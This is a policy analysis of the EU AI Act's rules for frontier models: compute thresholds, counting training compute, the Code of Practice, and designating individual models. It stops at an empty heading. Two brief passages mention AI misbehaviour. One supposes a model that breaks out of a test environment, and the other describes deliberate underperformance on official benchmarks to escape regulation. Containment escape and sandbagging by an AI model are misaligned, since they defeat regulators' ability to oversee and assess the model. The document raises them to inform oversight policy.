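# Where safety advocates can still influence the EU AI Act's rules for frontier models

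## What the AI Act fixes for frontier models and what it leaves open

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. How strictly it regulates an AI system depends on how much harm the system could do, while the rules for a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model depend on the model's capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026. A GPAI model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Examples are OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models. Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, added a chapter on these models to the European Commission's 2021 proposal. The final text appeared in July 2024. The duties for GPAI models have applied since 2 August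 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

Those duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. They apply wherever the company is based. Frontier models, the most capable GPAI models of the day, come mostly from American and Chinese companies, and the Act covers them once they are on the EU market.

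The AI Act's duties for frontier models are short, and their wording is settled. Later decisions determine how many models the duties cover, what a provider must do to meet them and what happens to a provider that doesn't. Many of these decisions are still open as of December 2026. Safety advocates (researchers, non-profits and campaigners who want the Act to reduce severe risks from frontier models) can try to influence each decision, but their chances of success vary widely.

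### Two tiers of duties

The lower tier covers every provider of a GPAI model. As a working test, the Commission looks for a model that can generate language, or images or video from text, and whose training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps), according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines. Article 53 then imposes four duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page gives in their current form:

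- The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model. It hands this over on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models, or to national authorities.
- Companies that build products on the model must get enough information from the provider to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act.
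- The provider needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rights holders who have opted out of data mining.
- It must publish a summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

A provider that openly releases its model, including the weights, under a free licence is exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model is in the upper tier. In practice, the lower tier requires records and transparency, so a provider could meet every requirement with a dangerous model as long as it documented the model properly.

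The upper tier is for GPAI models with systemic risk. The Act uses that term for risks that come with the most advanced capabilities, could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and can spread through the many products built on one model. A model enters the tier if it has "high impact capabilities". Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, the law presumes such capabilities once training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the Commission's marker for a GPAI model. The Commission can also place a model in the tier by decision, whatever its training compute. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 52*, a provider whose model qualifies on capabilities must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception.

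The provider then has four duties on top of the lower tier's, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out in a few lines. It must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks from developing, releasing or using the model. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". It must also ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, which for a frontier company largely means preventing theft of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

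Article 55 leaves out most of what a safety engineer would need to know. It names no dangerous capability to test for, sets no level of risk at which a provider must hold a model back, and does not require an outside evaluator. It also sets no reporting deadline in days and no specific level of security. The definition of a serious incident is more concrete. It covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. But it refers to the malfunctioning of an AI system rather than a model, and it requires that harm has already happened. A model that broke out of a test environment without hurting anyone might not count.

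It is also not entirely clear when the duties begin. Article 55 extends to risks from a model's development, but Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Someone will have to decide how the two articles apply to a model that a company has trained and uses internally but has not released.

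Drafting a law this way is defensible, because specific tests written into the Act in 2024 would have been out of date by the time the duties applied. But it also means that whoever supplies the specifics largely decides how strict the law is.

### Who takes the later decisions, and with which instruments

Of the four bodies that matter, only the AI Office takes decisions that bind providers. Legally, the Office is the Commission, because the Act treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. The AI Board has one representative per member state and advises the Commission on applying the Act, including the GPAI rules. The AI Office runs the Board's secretariat and attends without a vote, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VII*, a law firm's edition of the governance rules. The Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 independent experts for two years in June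 2026, as era.gv.at's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported. The panel advises the AI Office on GPAI models and can send it a qualified alert, a reasoned warning that allows the Commission to use its investigative powers. The Advisory Forum brings together industry, start-ups, academia and civil society, and prepares opinions when the Board or the Commission requests them.

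The instruments differ mainly in which part of the law they can touch.

A delegated act is a Commission measure that changes or adds non-essential parts of a law. For GPAI models, the Commission can use delegated acts to amend the compute threshold and its supporting benchmarks, update the criteria for designating individual models, set methods for measuring things such as training compute and energy use, and revise the lists of required documentation. Before adopting one, it must consult experts from each member state. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which either can extend by another three, and an objection from either stops the act. Either institution can also revoke the power altogether. Delegated acts can change which models are in the upper tier, but they cannot change what providers in that tier have to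 do, because none of these powers extends to Article 55.

Implementing acts set uniform conditions for applying a law. The Commission adopts them under the scrutiny of a committee of member states, and Parliament cannot veto them. The Commission needs an implementing act to set the detailed procedure for GPAI enforcement. It can also use one to impose common rules for Articles 53 and 55 if it finds the Code of Practice inadequate. That is the only way the Commission and the committee could, by themselves, turn Article 55's general wording into binding detail.

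For now, most of the detail comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025 that providers can use to show they meet their duties. The AI Office organises the drafting, and civil society organisations and academics "may support the process". The Commission then assesses whether the Code covers the duties, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Until July 2026, the Commission could also have approved a code by implementing act and given it general validity across the EU. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act that month, removed this power. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), this is because codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that anyone who follows a document meets the duties it covers.

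Only a harmonised standard creates that presumption. This is a technical standard that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and that the Commission then cites in the Official Journal. Once one exists for a GPAI duty, providers can no longer rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with that duty. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standard for GPAI models, according to the European Parliament's researchers. A provider that uses neither a code nor a standard has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance" and wait for the Commission's assessment. The Commission will probably compare any alternative with the Code, so the Code carries more weight than its voluntary status suggests.

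Commission guidelines explain how the Commission reads the Act. They do not bind the courts, but a company that ignores them is relying on the courts to disagree with the Commission. The remaining instruments are a designation, which places a single model in the upper tier; an enforcement decision against one provider; and an amendment to the Act following one of its scheduled reviews.

Several instruments could affect how thoroughly a company must test whether its model helps people make biological weapons. A delegated act or a designation could determine whether the company has to test for this at all. The Code could describe suitable tests. A harmonised standard could fix a protocol, and a company that followed it would be presumed to comply. Guidelines could explain when in a model's life the duty begins. An enforcement decision would settle whether one company's testing had been good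 enough, subject to appeal. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to write the test into Article 55 itself.

| Instrument | Who decides | Who can block it | Does it bind? | Formal way in for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | Commission | Parliament or Council, within three to six months | Yes | No seat in the process; the Commission normally takes public comments on a draft |
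| Implementing act | Commission | Committee of member states | Yes | No seat; public comments on important drafts |
| Designation | Commission | Nobody beforehand; the provider can go to court, or request reassessment after six months | Yes, for one model | None directly; the scientific panel can send a qualified alert |
| Guidelines | Commission, with the AI Board involved | Nobody | No | None by right; the Commission may consult |
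| Code of Practice | AI Office organises, Commission assesses | Commission, by finding it inadequate; each provider, for itself, by not signing | No, but signatories can rely on it | Yes: civil society and academia may support the drafting |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Commission, by not requesting or not citing it | No, but it gives a presumption of conformity | Yes: through national standards bodies and recognised stakeholder organisations |
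| Enforcement decision | Commission, through the AI Office | Court of Justice, afterwards | Yes, for one provider | Narrow: companies that build on a model can complain, and the scientific panel can send an alert |
| Legislative review | Commission reports and proposes; Parliament and Council decide | Parliament or Council | Yes, once law | Weak: the Commission must take "other relevant bodies or sources" into account |

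The last entry comes from the European Commission's *Article 112* page, which lists an evaluation of the AI Office's powers and resources as due by 2 August 2028 and a report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029.

The table shows that advocates have the most formal opportunities to influence the Code and the standards, neither of which binds providers. Where the Commission can bind a company directly, outsiders mostly have to persuade officials or supply evidence to people who have standing. This is less of a handicap if the officials are short of technical evidence, but access still depends more on relationships and reputation than on rights.

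### What the Commission put first in 2026

The Act sets few deadlines for these decisions, so the Commission largely chooses their order. The best public evidence of that order is an internal note from early February 2026. The note became known through MLex's news report *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, which LexisNexis summarized in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

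The Commission's top priority was the implementing act on the procedure for enforcing the GPAI rules, including fines and safeguards for companies. Its other priorities included a review of the compute threshold, regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments for new AI systems) and the AI Office's role in market surveillance. It "de-prioritised" the systemic-risk criteria, energy reporting and codes of practice. LexisNexis adds that it was uncertain whether this ruled out their adoption in 2026.

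The note deserves some weight because officials wrote it for their own planning and had no audience to please. But it is a single, ten-month-old document that outsiders know only second-hand. It covers only secondary legislation (delegated and implementing acts), so it doesn't show whether the Commission planned to designate a model, revise its guidelines or request a standard.

The entry on codes of practice probably referred to the power to approve a code by implementing act, since drafting or updating a code is not legislation. If so, the Omnibus abolished that power five months later, and the entry is poor evidence that the Commission had lost interest in the Code itself. The "systemic-risk criteria" are most likely those in Annex XIII, which the Commission applies when it designates individual models. The Commission can still designate models while work on the criteria is postponed,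 because the existing ones remain in force. But the delay suggests that in early 2026 the Commission preferred to adjust the numerical threshold before refining the case-by-case test.

### A yardstick for comparing the venues

Advocacy groups are small, and nobody can work on all eight instruments at once. Five questions make the choice easier to argue about.

1. How much would the decision change? What counts is the difference in what frontier companies do about severe risks, whatever the legal rank of the instrument. A voluntary code that every large developer follows can matter more than a binding act on documentation formats.
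2. How likely is the decision soon? Frontier models change within months, so a rule that arrives in 2029 may govern systems quite unlike the ones its drafters had in mind.
3. How far can an outsider move it? A formal right to take part helps. It often helps more if the people deciding lack something that advocates can supply, such as test results or workable draft text.
4. What does the work cost? A reply to a consultation takes days, while following a technical standard from first draft to publication can occupy a specialist for years.
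5. How easily can someone reverse it? The Commission can rewrite its guidelines alone. Changing a delegated act means adopting another one and waiting out the objection period, and changing the Act takes Parliament and the Council, though the Omnibus came only two years after the original text.

Effect, likelihood and influence multiply, so advocates gain little by pursuing an excellent rule with almost no chance of adoption or a near-certain decision that outsiders cannot change. The product of these three must then be weighed against cost. Reversibility is harder to rate because it can help or hurt. A safeguard is less valuable to advocates if the next Commission can quietly delete it, but a badly designed rule does less damage if someone can fix it quickly. Nobody has good enough data to quantify any of this reliably, so the ratings are judgements. A reader who thinks dangerous capabilities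 are one year away will give the second question far more weight than one who thinks they are ten years away.

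## The case for working on the compute threshold

The Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and for most frontier models this threshold decides whether the upper tier's duties apply. The Commission can change the threshold without reopening the Act, so one binding decision could change whether dozens of models must be tested for severe risks. The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, and France and Germany have already lobbied to raise it. If safety advocates stay away, the Commission will mostly hear from governments and companies that want fewer models covered.

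### How Article 51 puts a model in the upper tier

In the current text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, Article 51 puts a model in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines elsewhere as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These must be assessed using "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", but the article doesn't specify a benchmark or a score. Under paragraph 2, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have these capabilities without that assessment.

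The compute threshold matters because it determines whether the provider or the Commission has to act first. A provider whose model is above the threshold must notify the Commission, and if it thinks the model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk tier, it has to make that case. A model below the threshold is still legally in the tier if it has high-impact capabilities. But without an agreed benchmark, its provider can plausibly claim not to have known, so in practice the Commission would have to find the model and designate it. Raising the threshold would therefore shift work from companies to officials without establishing that any model is safe.

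Under paragraph 3, the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators, "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". This is a duty, though the Commission judges when it arises. The paragraph leaves open whether the compute threshold should rise or fall, and there is a respectable legal argument for each. If "state of the art" means the current frontier, the threshold should rise as training runs grow. But the paragraph also gives algorithmic improvements as a reason to act, and better algorithms let a developer reach the same capabilities with less compute, which points to a lower threshold.

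### How the Commission would change the number

Article 97 sets the procedure for delegated acts. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced three of its paragraphs in July 2026 to add powers on other subjects, but did not change the terms for the threshold. Under the version on the European Commission's *Article 97* page, the Commission holds the power for five years from 1 August 2024, and the power renews for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. Before changing the threshold, the Commission must consult the member states' experts, but it does not have to follow their advice. It then adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time, which starts a three-month objection period that either can extend to six. If both tell the Commission early that they won't object, the act can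 enter into force sooner.

An act adopted in early February 2027 would normally take effect in early May, or in early August if Parliament or the Council asked for more time. They can accept or reject the act but can't change the threshold it sets. Under the EU treaties, rejection needs a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council, here at least 72% of member states (20 of 27) representing at least 65% of the population. Few technical measures provoke that much opposition. Advocates will therefore have most of their influence before adoption, while officials are still choosing the threshold and national experts are commenting on it.

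Revoking the Commission's power is the stronger measure, but acts already in force stay valid, so revoking it after an unwelcome change would keep that change and leave the Commission unable to reverse it.

### A worked example

Training compute is easy to approximate for a standard language model. Each token, the word fragment that a model processes, takes about two operations per parameter on the way forward through the network and about four on the way back, when training adjusts the parameters. This gives

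compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the result is

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is more than twice the current threshold, so the Act presumes that this model has high impact capabilities. If the threshold were 10^26, the model would fall well below it and the presumption would no longer apply. A developer would have to train a model of the same size on about 83 trillion tokens to reach the new threshold.

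A second way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved (utilisation). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, puts the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 chip near 10^15 FLOP per second and typical utilisation between 20% and 60%. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 such chips would finish the example run in about ten weeks.

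A model's architecture can determine whether it crosses the threshold. Some models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and Erben and colleagues count only the active ones. If the example model used 20 billion of its 200 billion parameters per token, its training compute would be 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the current threshold.

### Which compute counts

The Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training and leaves the details open. The European Commission filled them in with its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under the general rule in the annex, providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, including any that directly contributes to updating the parameters.

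The compute used to generate synthetic data (training text written by a model) counts toward the total if the data is not publicly accessible. The provider must include the compute spent on samples it discarded. Suppose the developer in the example used a 200-billion-parameter model to write 10 trillion tokens of private text and kept the best tenth. Generating text needs only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter for each token, so this adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 2.8 × 10^25, excluding any training on the text it kept. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data.

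The annex doesn't name reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. But the general rule covers it because it updates the model's parameters, and the attempts seem to count as private synthetic data. How much this matters depends on the developer. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of its R1 model's compute after the initial training phase. They calculate that fine-tuning took about 1% of the compute for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

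The exclusions are at least as important. Providers can leave out compute used for safety testing, failed experiments, and training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning. They can also leave out the compute used to train a parent model for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. A company could train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, keep it in-house, and distil it into a product that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The product would stay below the threshold, although much of its ability came from a training run about sixty times as large. The company would still have to count the compute the parent used to generate private data for the product.

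The choice of estimation method also matters for models near the threshold. Providers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30%. Erben and colleagues compared parameter-based and hardware-based estimates for 23 models and found that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They wanted providers to report both figures and use the geometric mean, partly because a large gap between the two would help regulators spot undercounting. The Commission's rules let a provider pick one method, although it must document its assumptions.

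Advocates could also target how the Commission counts training compute, which is less visible than the threshold itself. If the Commission began counting the compute used to train a distilled model's parent, many distilled models would move into the upper tier without any change to Article 51. It could do this by revising its own guidelines, with no objection period. However, the next Commission could undo that revision more easily than an amendment to Article 51, and a provider could challenge the interpretation in court.

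### How many models are above the line

The best public count comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute. It lists 33 models that it estimates used at least 10^25 FLOP, plus 22 that probably used less but may have reached that level. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the true number as of December 2026 must be higher.

Of the 33 models, 25 have a numerical estimate, and only two of those estimates exceed 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The other eight have no estimate because their developers disclosed too little. On a separate overview page, Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

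Projections of the number of models above a given threshold vary widely. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. For the current threshold of 10^25, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues projected 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026, a range wide enough to suggest that the number was very hard to predict.

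The number of models also overstates the burden on regulators. The 33 models on Epoch's list come from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of those models. A regulator that already knows a company's safety procedures can build on that knowledge when it assesses each new release.

### The case for a higher number

France moved first, asking the Commission in a paper of 20 January 2025 to update the threshold, criteria and indicators before the duties began to apply that August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By July, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). CCIA, a trade body for technology companies, also favours raising it. France has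 an obvious commercial interest, because both Mistral models on Epoch's list fall between 10^25 and 10^26. Germany's interest is less direct, as the list has no German developer.

The argument has merit whatever its advocates' motives. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP match the most advanced models. That was usually true in 2023, when 10^25 was about the scale of GPT-4. A model trained with that much compute today is unlikely to match the leaders, so the presumption is now wrong for many models near the threshold. Companies then have to rebut it for each model, and officials have to read the rebuttals.

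Erben and colleagues recommend raising the compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They think a compute threshold works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that the current one also covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their report is not the Commission's position, and they also accept that 10^25 "may be reasonable depending on regulatory goals".

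Part of their case is that regulators can properly assess only a limited number of models. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). But the study assumes that each covered model may need a "conformity assessment", and the Act requires no such approval for GPAI models. The provider does the risk assessment, and the AI Office chooses which models to examine. A small staff is a good reason to set priorities within the tier, but a weaker reason to release companies from assessing their own models.

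The threshold would also need raising again soon. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate it would catch up with a tenfold increase in the threshold in roughly 17 months. If Epoch's median projection is right, a threshold of 10^26 would cover more than the intended 10 to 20 models in early 2027, before a new delegated act could take effect. Following the top-20 principle would therefore require a series of increases, each with its own objection period of three to six months.

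A formula could avoid the repeated acts. Erben and colleagues discuss tying the threshold to the largest known training run, perhaps at a tenth of it, which would currently mean 5 × 10^25 with Grok 4 as the reference. They warn that companies couldn't plan around a changing threshold and that leading developers could influence it by choosing what to disclose. It is also unclear whether a power to "amend the thresholds" allows the Commission to replace a number with a formula.

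### The case for keeping it

The best argument for the 10^25 FLOP threshold is based on how dangerous a model is rather than how it ranks against other models. A model that could give useful help with a biological weapon doesn't become harmless when a better model comes out. As algorithms improve, a training run of 10^25 FLOP produces a more capable model each year, so the level of capability at which a fixed threshold applies is already rising. On this view, the threshold should stay where it is or even fall.

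Erben and colleagues acknowledge the efficiency point but argue that society adapts, so a capability that was once risky may matter less when defenders have better tools and people know what to expect. That is plausible for phishing or fake images but much less convincing for biological weapons, where a defence such as a vaccine stockpile can take years to build. Much of the disagreement about the threshold is over whether a given level of capability becomes less dangerous with time, and whether it does so as quickly as the compute needed to reach it falls.

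The two possible errors also have different consequences. If the threshold is too low, the provider of a harmless model has to notify the Commission and argue its case, whereas if it is too high, officials have to notice a dangerous model that nobody told them about. For open models, setting it too high may do permanent harm, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Open models below the threshold are also exempt from the lower tier's documentation duties, so the Commission would have less information about them.

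This argument has a legal weakness because the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, and a threshold that mostly covers less advanced ones fits that definition badly. Advocates who want an absolute standard of danger need the Commission to interpret the text more broadly than its wording supports, or legislators to change it.

### Rebuttal and capability measures

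According to Bertuzzi, experts including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio favour a compromise that would revise the threshold and add a rebuttal mechanism. The threshold could then stay fairly low without subjecting harmless models to the rules for frontier models.

Providers already have a version of this right, since they can argue for an exception when they notify the Commission of a model. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the upper-tier duties end once the Commission accepts the argument and informs the provider. If the Commission refuses, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a company that stops complying while it waits risks being in breach. The existing procedure lacks a standard of proof. Neither the Act nor the FAQ gives a test score that would qualify a model for an exception, and a useful reform would probably supply one.

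Article 51(3) explicitly allows the Commission to add capability measures. The reasons for wanting them have been clear since early 2025, when LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) listed efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning as threats to compute thresholds. Another problem is that letting a model reason for longer when it answers a question can make it much more capable, but the compute this uses doesn't count towards training.

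The evidence on small models is suggestive but narrow. Erben and colleagues describe a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on a standard test of school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of the original compute. They add that such models seem less flexible across different fields than larger ones. Compute predicts average performance over many tasks fairly well but performance on any single task poorly, which is a problem for a regulator worried about a few specific dangers.

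Still, developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, while benchmarks require a trained model. Benchmarks also become outdated quickly, and a company that wanted to stay out of the tier could try to make its model underperform on the official ones. Compute works better as an initial screen, with capability tests used later to add capable models that fall below the threshold and remove less capable ones above it.

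### Would the leading developers be covered anyway?

The main objection to working on the threshold is that it hardly matters for the companies that worry advocates most, because their flagship models are so large that any plausible threshold would cover them. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 allows a rough check. The table shows the highest figure Epoch AI gives for each developer.

| Developer | Highest estimate on the list | With a threshold of 10^26 |
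|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 | Stays covered |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Probably stays covered |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25; no figure for o3 or GPT-4.1 | Unclear |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25; no figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unclear |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth, 5.2 × 10^25 (preliminary) | Loses the presumption |
| Zhipu | GLM-4-Plus, 3.6 × 10^25 | Loses the presumption |
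| ByteDance | Doubao-pro, 2.5 × 10^25 | Loses the presumption |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2, 2.1 × 10^25 | Loses the presumption |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B, 1.8 × 10^25 | Loses the presumption |
| Aramco, Huawei, Inflection | 1.0 to 1.1 × 10^25 | Lose the presumption |

The objection is reasonably strong for the four companies at the top. They have released new models since mid-2025, and the newest flagships probably used more compute than the ones in the table. But outsiders can't confirm this, because the companies rarely publish figures. Epoch's estimates of compute from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model it puts at 6 × 10^25 FLOP could be above or below 10^26.

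There is also some evidence that size has become a less reliable guide to capability at the frontier. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and that the big companies have invested heavily in algorithmic efficiency. If a less efficient developer can do the largest training run without producing the best model, a threshold tied to the largest runs could miss some of the best models.

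The objection fails for the second rank of developers. Eight of the twelve developers in the table would have had no listed model above 10^26. They include Meta, Mistral and Nvidia, which have all released large open-weight models. Some of the eight have probably trained larger models since, but a higher threshold would at least delay their return to the tier.

The duties also apply to models rather than companies, so OpenAI would still have to assess its flagship, but not necessarily a smaller model that it sells to far more people. Keeping the present threshold of 10^25 doesn't fully solve this either, because Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o3-mini and o4-mini, are probably already below it. The reply about efficient models is therefore a better argument for capability measures than for any particular compute threshold.

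### Where the decision stands, and what to ask for

The Commission does not appear to have proposed a new compute threshold by early December 2026. Bertuzzi reported that in July 2025 it planned to brief member states at the AI Board's September meeting and preferred to keep the question separate from the wider simplification of EU digital law. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 experts and governments had urged an update, but the Commission still hadn't committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. Parliament and the Council then amended the Act in July without changing the 10^25 threshold.

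Officials may have delayed the review because they find the current threshold tolerable while enforcement is new, particularly as they can concentrate on the largest companies anyway, or because they had more urgent work. Either way, pressure to raise the threshold will grow as more models are covered, and officials are more likely to make a decision in 2027 than to leave it alone indefinitely.

Advocates would probably lose if they simply opposed raising the compute threshold, because the legal definition supports raising it and so do two of the largest member states. It would be better to ask for a delegated act that both raises the threshold and adds capability benchmarks, so that a smaller model that scores close to the frontier on dangerous tasks stays in the tier. Mistral and similar companies would get relief for models that really are behind the frontier, and the Commission could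 defend itself against the charge that it had deregulated just by changing a number.

This work takes less effort than work in most of the other venues. A well-argued submission takes weeks, and national experts in the 25 capitals other than Paris and Berlin may have given the matter little thought. Advocates mostly lack evidence about models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. If tests found that several of these models help with biological weapons or cyberattacks nearly as much as the flagship models do, a 10^26 threshold without benchmarks would be hard to defend. If the tests found them far behind, advocates could accept the 10^26 threshold and lose very little.

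## The case for designating individual models and using the scientific panel's alerts

Distillation and more efficient training can produce dangerous models that fall below any compute threshold the Commission chooses. The Act lets the Commission designate such models individually. Parliament, the Council and committees of member states do not vote on the decision.

The argument for working on designation is that a well-evidenced file on one model can achieve what a general rule change can't. A new threshold affects every developer, so governments with companies to protect get involved and officials look for a compromise. A file on a single model raises the narrower question of whether that model is as capable or influential as the most advanced ones. A small group with good test results may be able to answer that better than anyone except the provider. If the Commission agrees, the provider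 takes on all the upper tier's duties. The Commission would also have to explain how it had applied its criteria, which would show other companies what evidence is enough.

### From notification to reassessment

The process of placing a model in the upper tier ordinarily starts when its provider notifies the Commission. Under the July 2026 text of Article 52 on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the provider has two weeks to do this from when the model has high-impact capabilities or from when the provider learns that it will have them. Developers usually know before a training run that it will cross the threshold because they reserve computing power well in advance, according to the recital on early notification in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure*, a law firm's edition of the text. The notification must include the information that shows the model qualifies.

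To claim an exception, the provider must show that the model, "due to its specific characteristics", poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities. If the argument isn't "sufficiently substantiated", the Commission must reject it and the model stays in the systemic-risk tier. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that nobody has notified, it may designate the model under paragraph 1. Under paragraph 4, it may also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Both powers are discretionary, so even strong evidence does not oblige the Commission to act. The provider has no formal right to claim an exception at this stage, although EU law generally requires the Commission to hear a company before taking a decision against it. The provider can challenge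 the designation in court afterwards.

The provider can also ask the Commission to reassess the model, but only after six months and only with "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. A designation is therefore fairly secure for half a year, a substantial part of a frontier model's commercial life.

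The Commission must publish a list of all models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list would be the easiest way for outsiders to see which models are missing from the systemic-risk tier.

### The criteria in Annex XIII

Annex XIII has seven criteria, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces. An outsider can investigate some of them much more easily than others.

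| Criterion | What an outsider can usually establish for a commercial model |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Little, unless the weights are open |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | Little |
| (c) Training compute, or a substitute such as cost, time or energy | A rough estimate |
| (d) Types of input and output, including specific ones such as biological sequences | Nearly everything |
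| (e) Benchmarks and other evaluations, including autonomy, adaptability to new tasks and access to tools | A great deal, by testing the model |
| (f) High impact on the internal market because of the model's reach | Little; the provider holds the figures |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | Sometimes a total that the company has announced |

Criterion (f) contains the only numerical presumption. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the internal market once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. A popular model could reach that figure quickly, but the presumption covers only this one criterion, so reaching it doesn't put the model in the upper tier. Criterion (g) has no figure, although *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) gives a figure of one million for it.

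A model's reach, which Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) define as the number of people who interact with it directly, may add little to a file about severe risks. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, they worry mostly about political, social and cultural biases that are each too slight to matter in one conversation but add up across millions of users. They think such harms are almost certainly happening already, but that reach alone doesn't plausibly cause catastrophes. They propose that providers above certain thresholds report monthly user numbers to the regulator. For safety advocates, those numbers would be most useful alongside evidence of a dangerous capability, since a model that helps with cyberattacks is worse if millions of people can use it.

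Carey points out that it is unclear whether the Commission may look beyond the seven criteria or how it should weigh them. Under the European Commission's *Recital 111*, it should make an "overall assessment", so a model with modest compute can qualify if its test results are strong enough. But a provider could argue in court that the Commission had weighed the criteria arbitrarily.

The Commission can amend Annex XIII by "specifying and updating" its criteria in a delegated act, with the same objection period as for the compute threshold. A useful amendment would specify which test results show that a model is equivalent to the frontier, or would add the compute of the larger model from which a model was distilled. But the Commission gave the systemic-risk criteria low priority in early 2026. A file that relies on the existing criteria doesn't have to wait for that work.

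### ESM3 as a test case

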